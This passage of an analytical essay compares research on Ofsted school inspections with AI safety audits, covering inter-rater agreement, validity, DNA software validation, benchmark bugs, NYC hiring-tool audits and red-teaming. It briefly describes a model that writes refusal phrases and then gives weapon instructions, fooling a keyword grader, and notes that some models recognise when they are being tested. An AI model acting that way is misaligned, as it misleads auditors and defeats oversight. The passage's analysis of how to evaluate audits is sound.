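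After the first verdict, the researchers would split the pairs at random. Half would get first-hand evidence: interviews with staff they chose, raw test logs and access to test the system themselves. The other half would spend the same amount of time rereading the documents. Everyone would then give a second verdict. If agreement rose only among the auditors with first-hand evidence, that would support Ofsted's explanation of why its inspectors converged during the day. If it rose equally in both halves, extra time would be the likelier cause. The researchers should publish the full table of paired verdicts, as Ofsted did, because readers could not tell from a single percentage whether the disagreements were small or large.

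Confidentiality would be the main obstacle, since developers will not readily let a rival's auditor read their files. A regulator could require access for a sample, or check some verdicts itself. State auditors in New York did something similar when they re-examined employers under the city's bias audit law for automated hiring tools, and they found more apparent breaches than city officials had. A smaller version could be done without anyone's permission, because safety frameworks and system cards are already public. A university could ask a dozen people to grade the same ones separately and publish every grade.

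## Whether verdicts track quality

Auditors can all agree on a verdict and still be wrong. Suppose a developer tests whether its model refuses to help people make weapons, and a simple program counts every reply containing "I can't help with that" as a refusal. The model often writes those words and then gives the instructions anyway. The report shows a refusal rate of 98%, above the 95% the standard requires. A hundred auditors could read the report and all wrongly pass the model.

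Researchers need only a second auditor to measure agreement, but to measure validity they need some other evidence of quality to compare the verdicts with. For schools, they have mostly used exam results.

### Ofsted ratings and exam results

*School quality ratings are weak predictors of students' achievement and well-being* (von Stumm, Smith-Woolley and colleagues, 2020) compared secondary schools' overall Ofsted ratings with the results of 4,391 of their pupils. The pupils came from a long-running study of twins, one from each pair. Each pupil's result was the average of their grades in English, mathematics and science at GCSE, the national exams that pupils take at 16.

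The correlation between a school's rating and its pupils' grades was .21, so the ratings accounted for about 4% of the variation in grades (the square of the correlation). Much of that 4% arose because schools with better ratings admit pupils who already do better. Adjusting for pupils' test scores at age 11 and family background reduced the share to just under 1%.

These percentages make the ratings look slightly worse than they are, because even a perfect measure of school quality could not explain the large differences in grades between pupils at the same school. The gap in average grades between categories is easier to interpret: pupils at "outstanding" schools scored 0.94 of a grade higher than those at "inadequate" schools, or 0.4 of a grade higher after the adjustments. Over three subjects, the adjusted gap adds up to a little more than one grade in one subject. But few parents are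 choosing between the best and worst categories, and the adjusted gap between "good" and "outstanding" was only about 0.1 of a grade.

Defenders of Ofsted can reply that inspectors look at much more than exam preparation. *Requires Improvement* (2019), a report by the education think tank EDSK, found that 69% of primary schools below the government's minimum standard for results were rated "good" or "outstanding". The breadth of inspections may explain this. Inspectors may have seen good teaching behind the poor results, or they may have missed bad teaching.

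Von Stumm and colleagues tested part of this reply. The pupils in their study answered 14 questionnaires on matters such as happiness, bullying, ambition and relations with teachers. The correlations between their answers and their schools' Ofsted ratings ranged from −.04 to .07 and averaged .03. Only the correlation for homework behaviour remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

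The questionnaires are weak evidence too, because most pupils know only one secondary school and may think a chaotic one is normal. They also don't cover some of what inspectors check, such as staff background checks, which a school could neglect for years while its pupils were happy. The economist Iftikhar Hussain has found that ratings add information beyond test scores. Still, anyone who says that a rating measures something exams miss should be able to say what it is and how to check it.

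### Choosing a school from its report

Parents use the ratings to predict what a school will be like for their child, which is harder than describing the school on the day of the inspection. In *How useful are Ofsted inspection judgements for informing secondary school choice?*, Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims (2023) tested how well this works by imagining a parent choosing a school in October 2013 for a child who would start in September 2014, then looking at how 2,538 secondary schools did between 2014 and 2018.

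According to the researchers' summary in FFT Education Datalab's *Are Ofsted inspections helpful for choosing secondary schools* (2023), the latest Ofsted report was on average 1,040 days old by the time a child started at the school. Half of the headteachers had left since the inspection. Schools with better ratings did get better results later, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers allowed for pupils' earlier attainment, deprivation and the school's admissions policy.

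When they also allowed for the exam results that parents could have looked up at the time, they could not detect any difference between "good", "requires improvement" and "inadequate" schools. "Outstanding" schools did better by 0.1 of a standard deviation, but only if the inspection was less than five years old. For outcomes that inspectors can observe more easily than parents can, the researchers found small differences in absence and none in parents' satisfaction. Parents reported similar behaviour across the three lower ratings.

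Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims argue in *A response to Ofsted's work with schools inquiry* that poor predictions do not show that the inspections were bad. If Ofsted correctly fails a school and the school then improves, the rating will have predicted poorly, which "may be a sign of success". This is a fair point, but ratings that were mostly luck would also predict poorly. They also found that ratings less than two years old were more strongly related to pupils' progress than older ones, which would be surprising if the ratings contained no information to begin with.

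Ofsted's ratings probably contained some information that went out of date. An AI audit could go out of date faster. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts about as long as the average gap in this study, and in that time a developer could replace its main model several times.

### Whether separate grades measure separate things

The report cards that Ofsted introduced in November 2025 allow a different test of validity. If the six grades measure six different things, a fair number of schools should be strong in one area and weak in another. Tes' *Revealed* (2026) reported that just 5% of schools had both strengths and weaknesses, although ministers had promised "nuanced and granular" insight into schools.

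Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 March 2026* (2026) reports that 73% of schools received a mix of grades. This is compatible with the Tes figure, which covers a different period, because a school can have a mix of grades but no weakness, such as four at the expected standard and two at the strong standard. Tes presumably counted only schools with grades both above and below the expected standard.

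Even so, 5% is low. If every school had a 20% chance of a grade above the expected standard in each of the six areas and a 10% chance of one below it, and the areas were unrelated, about 32% of schools would have at least one of each (1 − 0.8⁶ − 0.9⁶ + 0.7⁶). Halving both chances would still give about 11%. These chances are invented, but they suggest that the grades are far from independent.

A school's grades in different areas may agree because schools that are good in one area really do tend to be good in others. A competent headteacher tends to hire good teachers, who plan a better curriculum, and pupils learn more as a result. Ofsted found that the grade for curriculum and teaching matched the grade for achievement in 80% of schools, and matched the grade for leadership and governance in 80% as well. This is roughly what we would expect if leadership affects teaching and teaching affects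 achievement.

The other explanation is the halo effect that Ofsted suspected in its lesson study, where a good overall impression raises every score. Older inspections have the same pattern. Von Stumm and colleagues found an average correlation of .59 between up to 26 separate inspection judgements per school, and a single underlying factor accounted for 59% of the variation. Before report cards were introduced, even the two grades most likely to differ were the same in 67% of schools, according to Schools Week's *More schools get positive Ofsted scores after headline grades ditched*.

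These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the same team gathers the evidence and agrees all the grades. Ofsted could learn more by having different inspectors grade different areas of the same school without talking to each other. If the grades still clustered, the halo effect could not be the main cause.

A single grade can also combine things that should be judged separately. Tes looked at 14 schools with a "needs attention" grade for attendance and behaviour. All 14 reports criticised attendance, but only three raised concerns about behaviour, and most praised it. A parent who saw only the grade could easily conclude that the pupils were badly behaved.

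A single grade for an AI developer's security could likewise hide that the company protects its model well but its customers' data poorly.

### Disadvantage and low grades

In November 2026, Chantler-Hicks reported in the education newspaper Schools Week that schools with more disadvantaged pupils were more likely to get low grades for achievement and for attendance and behaviour. Ofsted had already found part of this pattern in its first 921 report cards. Schools Week's *Ofsted admits relationship between disadvantage and achievement judgment* (2026) compared schools by how many pupils qualified for free school meals, the usual measure of poverty in English schools. Schools with above-average numbers were almost three times as likely as schools with below-average numbers to get one of the two lowest grades for achievement.

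Ofsted cautions in *The 'achievement' grade, attainment data and schools in challenging circumstances* (2026) that the sample covered only 4% of state schools and was not representative, since it visits weaker schools more often. But the pattern also held in the data for the full year.

These schools may really be worse on average. Poorer areas may find it harder to attract experienced teachers, and low attendance is a problem whoever is to blame for it. The chief inspector seems to lean towards this view. After the annual report also showed large regional differences in grades, Whittaker (2026), in *'Considerable' regional differences in Ofsted performance*, quoted the chief inspector's warning that "we do not yet have equality of opportunity in our country".

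Critics think Ofsted is penalising schools for their intake. Achievement grades draw on exam results, and children who start school behind their peers often finish behind them even if the teaching is excellent. FFT Education Datalab called such a measure "inherently biased" against schools with many disadvantaged pupils. In Schools Week's *Does Ofsted's approach to achievement data add up*, an official at the headteachers' union ASCL complained that the system judged schools for "issues that go beyond the front gates". The study by von Stumm and colleagues partly supports the critics, since differences between pupils accounted for most of the link it found between ratings and results.

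Ofsted's inclusion grade is supposed to assess how well a school serves pupils who face barriers to learning, yet schools with many pupils who have special educational needs were five times as likely to miss the standard, according to Tes' *High SEND schools 5 times more likely to miss Ofsted inclusion standard* (2026). These schools may be overstretched, or inspectors may find more to criticise where there are more such pupils.

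Researchers could test the critics' explanation by comparing schools whose pupils make equal progress from their starting points. If the schools with poorer pupils still got lower grades, that would be strong evidence that the grades penalise schools for their intake. Ofsted plans to compare schools with similar ones, which should make the grades fairer to staff. But if teaching is worse in poor areas, the comparison could also make that harder for parents to see.

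An auditor who compares AI developers' failure rates could similarly penalise the more careful company. A developer that tests its model with thousands of difficult attacks will probably report a higher failure rate than one that uses a hundred easy questions. The comparison is fair only if both models are given the same tests.

### The missing outcome measure for AI safety

Researchers can have these arguments about Ofsted because hundreds of thousands of pupils take externally marked national exams every year. Some AI audit verdicts can also be compared with later outcomes. If an auditor passes a hiring tool as fair, for example, researchers can later check whom it shortlisted.

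Audits of the most capable models mostly lack an outcome measure to check their verdicts against, because the harms that are most important to prevent are rare. Suppose ten developers pass an audit and ten fail it, and all twenty keep working for five years. Each developer that passed has a 1% chance of a severe accident per year, and each that failed has a 3% chance. On average, there would be 0.5 accidents in the first group and 1.5 in the second. The audit would be very informative, since developers that failed had three times the risk, but nobody could tell this from so few accidents.

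Researchers could instead count smaller incidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. These are more common, but the count depends on how closely people look for them. A school that records a lot of bullying may have a serious problem, or it may have staff who notice bullying and write it down. A developer that monitors its models closely will likewise find more incidents than one that does not, and a popular model will have more than an obscure one. Minor incidents may also have different causes from catastrophic ones, so a developer could prevent most minor incidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

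Independent red-teaming, in which outsiders deliberately try to make a model misbehave, can test an audit's verdict before an accident happens. Finding a dangerous behaviour that the audit missed is good evidence against the audit, but finding nothing is much less informative. If 3,000 randomly chosen tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,000 (the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests), which would mean 10,000 failures a day across ten million similar requests. This limit applies only if the tests resemble real use, and some models can recognise that they are being tested.

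A third option is to review old audit files and count the dangerous behaviours that came to light only later. This shows directly that an auditor missed something, but it mostly catches models that were wrongly passed. If an auditor wrongly fails a safe model and the developer never releases it, nobody will discover the mistake. People also examine famous models much more closely than obscure ones, so an obscure model can keep a clean record because hardly anyone has looked for problems.

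Red-teaming is probably the best of these measures for checking an audit, because researchers can control how hard they look. They could give one red team equal time with every model, including those that failed, without revealing the verdicts. If the models that passed were just as easy to break as those that failed, the audit would have little validity for the behaviours the team tested. The result would provide little evidence about dangers the team did not know how to look for.

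### Audits that met a standard but missed its purpose

When there is no outcome to check an audit against, people may judge it by whether it followed a recognised standard. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied a case where compliance was very little help in judging an audit. Crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse difficult DNA samples, such as mixtures of several people's DNA. The software estimates how strongly the evidence supports the claim that a suspect's DNA is in the sample.

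A laboratory must validate the software before using it in criminal cases, and the researchers treat these validation studies as audits. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets out what they must cover. Its main purpose is to establish which kinds of sample the software can handle reliably. Judges in two federal cases excluded results from samples outside the range the laboratory had established. Judges can also treat compliance with the standard as a reason to let a jury hear the evidence.

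The researchers found five public audit reports from four laboratories, all on a program called STRmix, and checked them against each relevant requirement. They could read all five as compliant, but no laboratory had used the failures it observed to rule out any kind of sample.

Analysts have to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample, and in one New York audit they underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Audits in Palm Beach and Maryland used the true number, which an analyst would not know in a real case. The Maryland laboratory reported that in up to 16% of tests, the software missed people whose DNA was present. The laboratory described this performance as expected, but it had not said beforehand what error rate would be too high.

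Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the wording of the standard. The standard requires laboratories to "address" accuracy, "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors and perform "sufficient" studies, without defining a minimum. It also lists accuracy and user input as separate requirements. A laboratory can therefore test the software's accuracy with perfect inputs, test separately what happens when the inputs change, and never find out how often real analysts would get the wrong answer.

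The researchers chose the most permissive reading of each requirement, so a strict assessor might have failed some of these audits. Only the Maryland report claimed to comply with ASB 018, and three of the others were older than the standard. Roughly a hundred such reports probably exist, and the five public ones may not be typical. Two of the researchers regularly testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software. The study is good evidence of what the standard permits, but it does not show how common such audits are or that any particular DNA result was wrong.

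The same could easily happen in AI, where developers told to "consider" misuse can produce files that comply with the rule without answering the question that prompted it. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards writers work out the least someone could do to satisfy each requirement. It would also help if developers had to state before testing what result would count as a failure, and if every audit had to name the uses that its evidence does not support.

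### How a bug can produce a good result

Even with better standards, auditors would still depend on the numbers in the file. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) looked for mistakes in their own audit of five safety benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for testing models) to see how such numbers go wrong. The audit used 200 questions from each benchmark and two small open models.

The researchers edited the questions to see how models' scores changed. An edit that changes only the layout or wording should leave a model's score about the same. On many benchmarks, an edit that changes the meaning should change the score. The researchers divided the effect of changing the meaning by the effect of changing the layout or the wording, whichever was larger. A high ratio suggested that the scores depended on the meaning of the questions rather than their layout or wording.

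Several bugs produced believable results. On two benchmarks, an edit to the labels on the answer options never reached the program that scored the model, so it had no effect on any question. A reader would have concluded that the model was stable. On a benchmark of social stereotypes, one model scored 0.99, which looks like almost perfect fairness, because the code counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer and the model chose it nearly every time.

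The researchers introduced another bug while fixing the first. Their new code looked for the answers "toxic" and "non-toxic" among the model's fifty most probable next words, usually found neither, and fell back on a default answer. Surface edits therefore had exactly zero effect, while edits to the meaning seemed to have an effect of 0.2 only because the correct answers had changed. The formula replaces a zero with 0.01, which gives a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 20. That would have looked like excellent evidence for the benchmark, even though the model's real answers had hardly affected the ratio. The researchers noticed the bug only because they inspected the model's raw probabilities.

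Some results were ambiguous even without a bug. On a test of social bias, one model's score did not change when the researchers changed the demographic group in a question. That could mean the model was fair, but it got only 34% of three-option questions right, so it may have been close to guessing.

Li and colleagues did not treat the result for any of their ten model-benchmark pairs as confirmed. No pair could have passed, because two of the six required checks were unfinished, so this outcome is not evidence about the benchmarks. One team's code also cannot show how common such bugs are elsewhere. But the team made these mistakes even though it was looking for mistakes, and several would not have shown up in a finished report.

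One proposal is for auditors to publish a log of every bug, including how they found it and how much the results changed when they fixed it. This would help, but a log is one more document that the organisation writes about itself. An auditor who wanted to check a score would need the code and the model's raw answers, and preferably the chance to run the test again.

School exams are better protected against this problem because the school does not write or mark them. An AI developer often designs, runs and scores its own tests. If the model does badly, the developer has an obvious reason to look for a bug, but if the model scores 0.99, the developer may not look. The bugs that remain in the audit file are therefore more likely to inflate the model's score than to lower it, even if everyone involved is honest.

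## Whether inspection improves institutions

Even an inaccurate audit could make a developer safer if preparing for it led the company to fix something. The argument for relying on a passed audit depends on audits changing what developers do. Researchers can test whether inspections have the same effect on schools, because pupils keep taking national exams after the inspectors leave.

### How an inspection could change a school

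*The strengths and limitations of using quantitative data to inform school inspections* (2024) sets out several ways an inspection could improve a school, in a framework adapted from earlier work by Jones and Tymms. Staff can learn from published standards what inspectors expect, so they may change their practice before anyone visits. Inspectors give feedback on what to improve. School leaders want to avoid the sanctions that can follow a bad verdict, such as new management. Parents who read the report can press for changes or choose another school, and a school that loses pupils also loses funding.

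An AI audit may include only some of these mechanisms. A company that fails to get a voluntary certificate has learned what the standard requires and received some feedback, but nobody will replace its management.

We can partly tell whether published standards, feedback or sanctions led schools to improve by looking at which schools improved. Standards apply to every school, including those that inspectors have not visited for years. Every inspected school gets feedback, but sanctions fall mainly on schools that fail. If only failing schools improve after an inspection, feedback alone is unlikely to be the reason.

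Parents respond mostly to extreme verdicts. *Not Just Test Scores* (Hussain, 2013) compared primary schools that failed inspection in 2005/06 with others that failed two years later. The early failures lost about 4% more of their pupils in the year after the verdict. An "outstanding" grade raised enrolment by about 3%, and the two middle grades, which most schools received, had no visible effect. The "outstanding" grade attracted pupils only after Ofsted began printing a headline grade at the front of its reports. A fail reduced enrolment by a similar amount before and after that change, perhaps because local newspapers were likely to report it anyway. If nearly every applicant gets an AI certificate, customers may take as little notice of it as parents took of the middle grades.

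Parents can also respond in unhelpful ways. *Parental Responses to Information About School Quality* (Greaves, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) found evidence that parents helped their children less after news about a school's quality, and that this lowered exam results even though the children worked more.

### Why it misleads to compare failed and passed schools

The simplest way to estimate the effect of a failed inspection is to compare later results at schools that failed and schools that passed. This comparison can understate or overstate the effect. Failing schools often have poorer pupils and weaker management, so their results may stay low even if the inspection helped. They may also improve for reasons unrelated to the inspection.

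Suppose a school's pupils normally average 50 marks, but one unlucky year group averages 44. The inspectors see the low results and fail the school. The next year group averages 50 as usual, so the inspection appears to have raised results by six marks. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Regression to the mean is a serious problem for research on Ofsted because inspectors gave test results a lot of weight. *The School Inspector Calls* (Hussain, 2013) found that when a primary school's results dropped ten percentile points in the year before an inspection, its chance of failing was three percentage points higher. That is a large increase, since only about 6% of schools failed at the time. Regulators could misjudge AI audits for the same reason. If they audit developers that have just had an unusually high number of incidents, the number will probably fall afterwards whether or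 not the audits help.

### Schools that only just failed

Allen and Burgess (2012), in *How should we treat under-performing schools?*, dealt with much of this problem by comparing secondary schools that only just failed with others that only just passed. Schools near the line should be similar, and luck partly determines which side they end up on. Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off is called a regression discontinuity design.

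Ofsted had no numerical pass mark, so the researchers had to construct one. Inspectors graded each school on between 19 and 65 separate criteria, depending on the year. The researchers estimated each school's chance of failing overall from the share of criteria it failed and the share on which it was merely "satisfactory". They had records of 5,124 inspections between 2002/03 and 2008/09, of which about one in twelve ended in a fail. Their main comparison was between the 200 best schools that failed and the 200 worst that passed.

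Inspectors had some discretion, so a school could fall on the failing side of the line and still pass. The researchers allowed for this by dividing the jump in exam results at the line by the jump in the chance of failing. As a simplified example, suppose crossing the line raises the chance of failing by 80 percentage points and later exam results by 0.08 of a standard deviation. If the improvement came only from the failing verdict, the effect of failing is 0.08 ÷ 0.8 = 0.1 standard deviations. The researchers also adjusted for pupils' backgrounds and earlier test scores, and for the trend in each school's results before the inspection.

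The table gives the estimated effect of a fail on pupils' average grades in their best eight GCSE subjects, in standard deviations:

| | 1 year later | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **200 schools each side, against the year before inspection** | 0.046 | 0.102 | 0.121 | 0.140 |
| **100 schools each side, against the year before inspection** | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.135 | 0.082 |
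| **200 schools each side, against the school's average over all years** | −0.011 | 0.033 | 0.049 | 0.058 |

In the top row, every estimate except the first is statistically significant. The first year probably shows little change because GCSE courses last two years and the pupils were already halfway through. An effect of 0.1 corresponds to about one extra grade in one or two of a pupil's eight subjects.

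The other rows give reason for caution. With 100 schools on each side, the two-year effect nearly disappears and none of the estimates is statistically significant, but a sample that small could easily miss a real effect of 0.1.

The bottom row uses a different baseline, and its gains are less than half as large. Failing schools' results had typically been declining for two or three years before the inspection, so part of the apparent gain was a recovery. Schools that just passed had declined by a similar amount beforehand, so regression to the mean probably does not explain all of the gain. But when Allen and Burgess added a standard adjustment for how close each school was to the pass/fail threshold, the margin of error grew about fivefold and they could no longer rule out no effect. A failing verdict probably did raise results, but the size of the gain is much less certain than the top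 row suggests.

They also split pupils into thirds by their chance of getting five good GCSEs. In the first year, the estimated gain was 0.01 for the lower third and about 0.08 for everyone else. By the third year, the lower third had gained 0.12, about as much as the middle third (0.11) and the top third (0.10). Their conclusion that lower-ability pupils gained little is therefore true of the first year but not the third.

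A school can raise its average by moving pupils into easier subjects, but it can't raise its maths and English results this way because both are compulsory. Two years after a failed inspection, maths results were up by 0.16 of a grade and English results by 0.11, which suggests that some teaching improved. Two years later, those gains had shrunk to 0.09 and 0.07, while the average over the best eight subjects was still rising. Schools may have come to rely more on easier subjects, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

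Most of these schools received a "Notice to Improve", the milder kind of fail, which came with no extra money. The school had to revise its plans within ten working days, inspectors returned six to eight months after the report to monitor progress, and a full inspection followed about a year after the fail. Leaders also had personal reasons to act. Failed schools were more likely to change headteacher within two years, and Hussain, Scrutinio and Telhaj (2026) found that inspection ratings substantially affect headteachers' pay and how often they leave state schools.

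The study covers only narrow failures, so it provides little evidence about schools that failed badly.

### Schools that failed early or late in the year

Hussain used the timing of inspections to separate the effect of failing from a rebound after bad luck. Primary school pupils in England take national tests at age 11, in the second week of May. A school that fails its inspection in October has about seven months to respond before the tests, while one that fails in June has already given them. The results come out in July, so June inspectors do not yet know how that year's pupils did. Inspectors therefore judged both groups of schools on similar information, and any rebound should be about the same in each.

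Hussain compared schools that failed inspection between September and November with schools that failed between mid-May and mid-July, over four academic years from 2005/06. The schools that failed early scored higher in the May tests, by 0.12 standard deviations in maths and 0.07 to 0.09 in English. Hussain estimates that this difference is equivalent to between a third and a half of a normal year's teaching, and the schools had at most eight months to achieve it.

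Pupils who had done worst in earlier tests gained most. The bottom quarter improved by 0.20 in maths and 0.14 in English, compared with 0.05 and 0.03 for the top quarter. Hussain suggests that teachers may have made less effort for children whose parents were less likely to complain, and that failing an inspection forced them to try harder. In the secondary schools Allen and Burgess studied, the weakest pupils took longer to benefit, perhaps because catching up is harder in the middle of a GCSE course.

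A failing school has strong reasons to inflate its scores, and Hussain tested three ways of doing so:

- **Keeping weak pupils out of the tests.** If schools had done this, adjusting for pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds should have removed much of the gain. It made little difference.
- **Concentrating on borderline pupils.** The government's main target was the share of pupils who reached a set level. The largest gains went to pupils at the bottom, many of whom were probably well below it. Hussain (2011), in *School inspections*, had nevertheless called the evidence on this point "mixed", while finding no group of pupils that lost out.
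- **Teaching to the test.** Gains from drilling pupils in test questions should fade quickly. Three years later, when the pupils had moved to secondary school, they were still 0.05 standard deviations ahead, about half the original gain.

Former pupils' results in tests at another school are the most convincing evidence, because their primary school has no control over those tests. An AI developer that fails a documentation-based audit may well submit better documents the next year, but the auditor would need first-hand evidence to know whether the system had improved.

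Hussain's evidence that ratings add information beyond test scores comes from a large national survey. In it, 14-year-olds reported how likely their teachers were to keep order, set homework and mark it, and parents reported how satisfied they were. Among schools with similar test scores and pupils, a rating two categories higher was associated with a difference of 0.21 standard deviations in pupils' reports and 0.17 in parents' satisfaction.

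Von Stumm and colleagues found almost no link between ratings and pupils' answers on happiness, bullying and relations with teachers. This result is closer to Hussain's than it looks, because Hussain's figures are for a difference of two categories out of four. Inspectors may also be better at judging whether teachers keep order than whether pupils are happy.

### Schools that did not improve

Other research is less encouraging. Inge de Wolf and Frans Janssens reviewed the existing studies in 2007 and found no clear answer on whether inspection visits improve schools. Allen and Burgess cite a 2004 English study by Rosenthal in which exam results fell in the year of an Ofsted visit and did not improve afterwards. In Germany, Gaertner and colleagues compared inspected schools with uninspected ones and found that teachers and leaders in both groups rated their schools' quality about the same.

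A poor grade might make a school worse. Bernardita Munoz-Chereau, Jo Hutchinson and Melanie Ehren compared 580 "stuck" schools, which had received only below-good grades for more than a decade, with 580 matched schools that had not. They also conducted 56 interviews and focus groups in 16 schools. The Nuffield Foundation's *How to support the improvement of ‘stuck’ schools?* (2022) summarises their findings.

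The stuck schools had more poverty, more teachers leaving and more pupils moving in and out. The researchers think repeated poor grades added to these problems. A low grade can deter wealthier families and make teachers more likely to leave, so the school is harder to improve by the time inspectors return. Some stuck schools also had so many monitoring visits and full inspections that staff had little time to carry out improvements in between.

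Munoz-Chereau and colleagues call a below-good grade a "modest contributing factor" to schools getting stuck. They found that having good schools nearby predicted getting stuck better than a school's own performance did. Many headteachers and teachers in the stuck schools valued Ofsted's role. The researchers selected the 580 schools because those schools had not improved, so the study cannot show what a poor grade does to a typical school.

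### Failing verdicts and routine visits

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because they concern different grades. Allen and Burgess compared schools that failed with schools that were just "satisfactory". But "satisfactory" was below good, and a school could get stuck on it without ever failing. A fail might therefore prompt one school to improve, while years of mediocre grades gradually weaken another. Also, even if failing helps on average, some failing schools will get worse.

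The studies also cover different kinds of inspection. Hussain, and Allen and Burgess, measured the combined effect of a failing verdict and its consequences, including public embarrassment, return visits and the threat of something worse. Most inspections end in a pass and have few of these consequences. In *Subjective Performance Evaluation in the Public Sector*, Hussain (2015) found that inspections had no effect on test scores at schools that received high ratings. These schools had less room to improve, but the result still suggests that evaluation and feedback alone do little in the short term. In a large experiment in India, school assessments and improvement plans also failed to raise pupils' learning.

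Broad studies of inspection could miss the benefit of failing because they average it over all inspected schools. For example, if one school in twelve fails and gains 0.1 standard deviations, and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is about 0.008 standard deviations, which few studies could detect.

None of the English studies can measure how the expectation of an inspection changes what schools do, because Ofsted inspects every state school and there is no uninspected group for comparison. The prospect of a visit might keep thousands of headteachers careful about safeguarding, for example, and none of these figures would show that benefit. Exam results also don't measure the distress that a failing grade causes staff.

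The best evidence that inspection improves schools comes from the minority of schools that fail and then face further checks. AI audits lack much of this process. A company that fails an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can usually correct its documents and try again in private, and California's SB 53 does not produce a verdict. Either could still improve a developer's practice by making expectations clear, but the school research provides little evidence that this happens.

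### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the AI audit law with the most field evidence. It covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Each year, these employers must have an independent auditor measure how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, and must post the results online. They must also tell applicants that they use the tool.

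The audits report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scored 0.3 could post that figure and comply, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

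In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked how many employers were complying with the law about five months after it took effect. They had 155 students act as job seekers and search 391 employers' websites. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that its tool is exempt,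 or has no such tool.

Employers could also withhold bad results. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the city relied on complaints to enforce the law, and an applicant who sees no notice has little reason to suspect that a tool was used. The researchers knew of no complaints when they published. Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse figures may not have posted them.

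In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 public audits they could find up to November 2024. Many had problems such as missing data on applicants' race or sex, or results combined in ways that were hard to interpret. They show that the ratio between groups' selection rates could often fall below 0.8 once the missing data are considered. For example, suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.83. If another 200 applicants left the question about sex blank, and all were women the tool rejected, the true rate for women is 250 in 1,200 and the ratio is 0.69.

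The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and found the city's compliance reviews inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one. The 17 instances were not proven breaches, and a single company could account for several, but the gap is too large to attribute to ordinary differences of judgement.

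The city agreed to most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The City Council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (*Local Law No. 25*, 2026).

We can learn a lot about compliance from this record, but almost nothing about whether the law has reduced discrimination. Still, there are reasons to doubt that the law had much effect in its first two years. The audits had no failing grade, and city officials rarely found a breach. The law relies heavily on applicants to avoid employers with unfair tools, much as parents can avoid a failing school. But applicants who need a job may apply anyway, and the audits, if applicants can find them at all, give a table of ratios rather than the one-word verdict that parents got.

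### Experiments with AI audits

It would be very hard to repeat the school studies with the companies that build the most capable models. Allen and Burgess started with more than 5,000 inspections and still had too few schools near the line for a precise answer.

Suppose a regulator chose five of ten developers at random, audited them, and found a year later that four of the five had improved, compared with one of the other five. Even if the audits did nothing and the same five companies would have improved anyway, a random draw would put at least four of them in the audited group about one time in ten (26 of the 252 possible draws). The developers would also copy each other's safeguards and hire each other's staff, so the audits might improve the unaudited companies too. And the regulator would need a way to measure improvement, which is difficult when serious accidents are rare.

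Smaller companies that use AI are more promising for a randomized trial because there are many of them. New York City could randomly choose half the employers with hiring tools to audit in the first year, audit the rest in the second, and test every tool at the end of the first year. The city would have to run those tests itself, perhaps by sending each tool the same fictitious applications. Otherwise the audited companies might appear fairer only because they had learned to write better reports. If audits reduced the share of tools with an impact ratio below 0.8 from 40% to 30%, the city would need about 350 tools in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

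Most employers lease their tools from software vendors, which complicates the design. If an audit of one employer led the vendor to fix its product, every other customer would benefit, including those still waiting for an audit. The city should therefore assign all employers that use the same vendor's product to the same group, though this would leave fewer independent cases. Employers waiting for an audit might also prepare early, which would make the audits look less effective than they are. A third group with no audit due for several years would help measure the effect of early preparation.

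The city could also vary what happens after an audit. Some employers would receive only private feedback, while others would also receive a public pass or fail, and a return visit within a year if they failed. If only the second group's tools became fairer, that would be good evidence that feedback alone is not enough, which the English studies can only suggest.

Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a regulator could randomise within each company. Outside testers might check a random half of the safeguards in each developer's safety framework, then return a year later to test all of them. If the safeguards checked the first time were stronger than the rest, the checks probably helped. But the developer might have moved staff from the unchecked safeguards to the checked ones.

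## Paperwork burden

An audit could make a developer's systems safer and still cost more than the improvement is worth. Most of the cost is staff time. Burden here means the time staff spend producing evidence that their work doesn't otherwise require.

Schools need attendance registers even without inspections, because staff must know who is in the building. But *Eliminating unnecessary workload around marking* (2016), by the Independent Teacher Workload Review Group, reports that some teachers in England also wrote "VF" in a pupil's book whenever they gave verbal feedback. The pupil had already heard the feedback, so the note was useful only to someone checking on the teacher. Similarly, engineers at an AI company need a log of failed tests to fix the model, but copying it into a different template for each auditor doesn't help them fix it.

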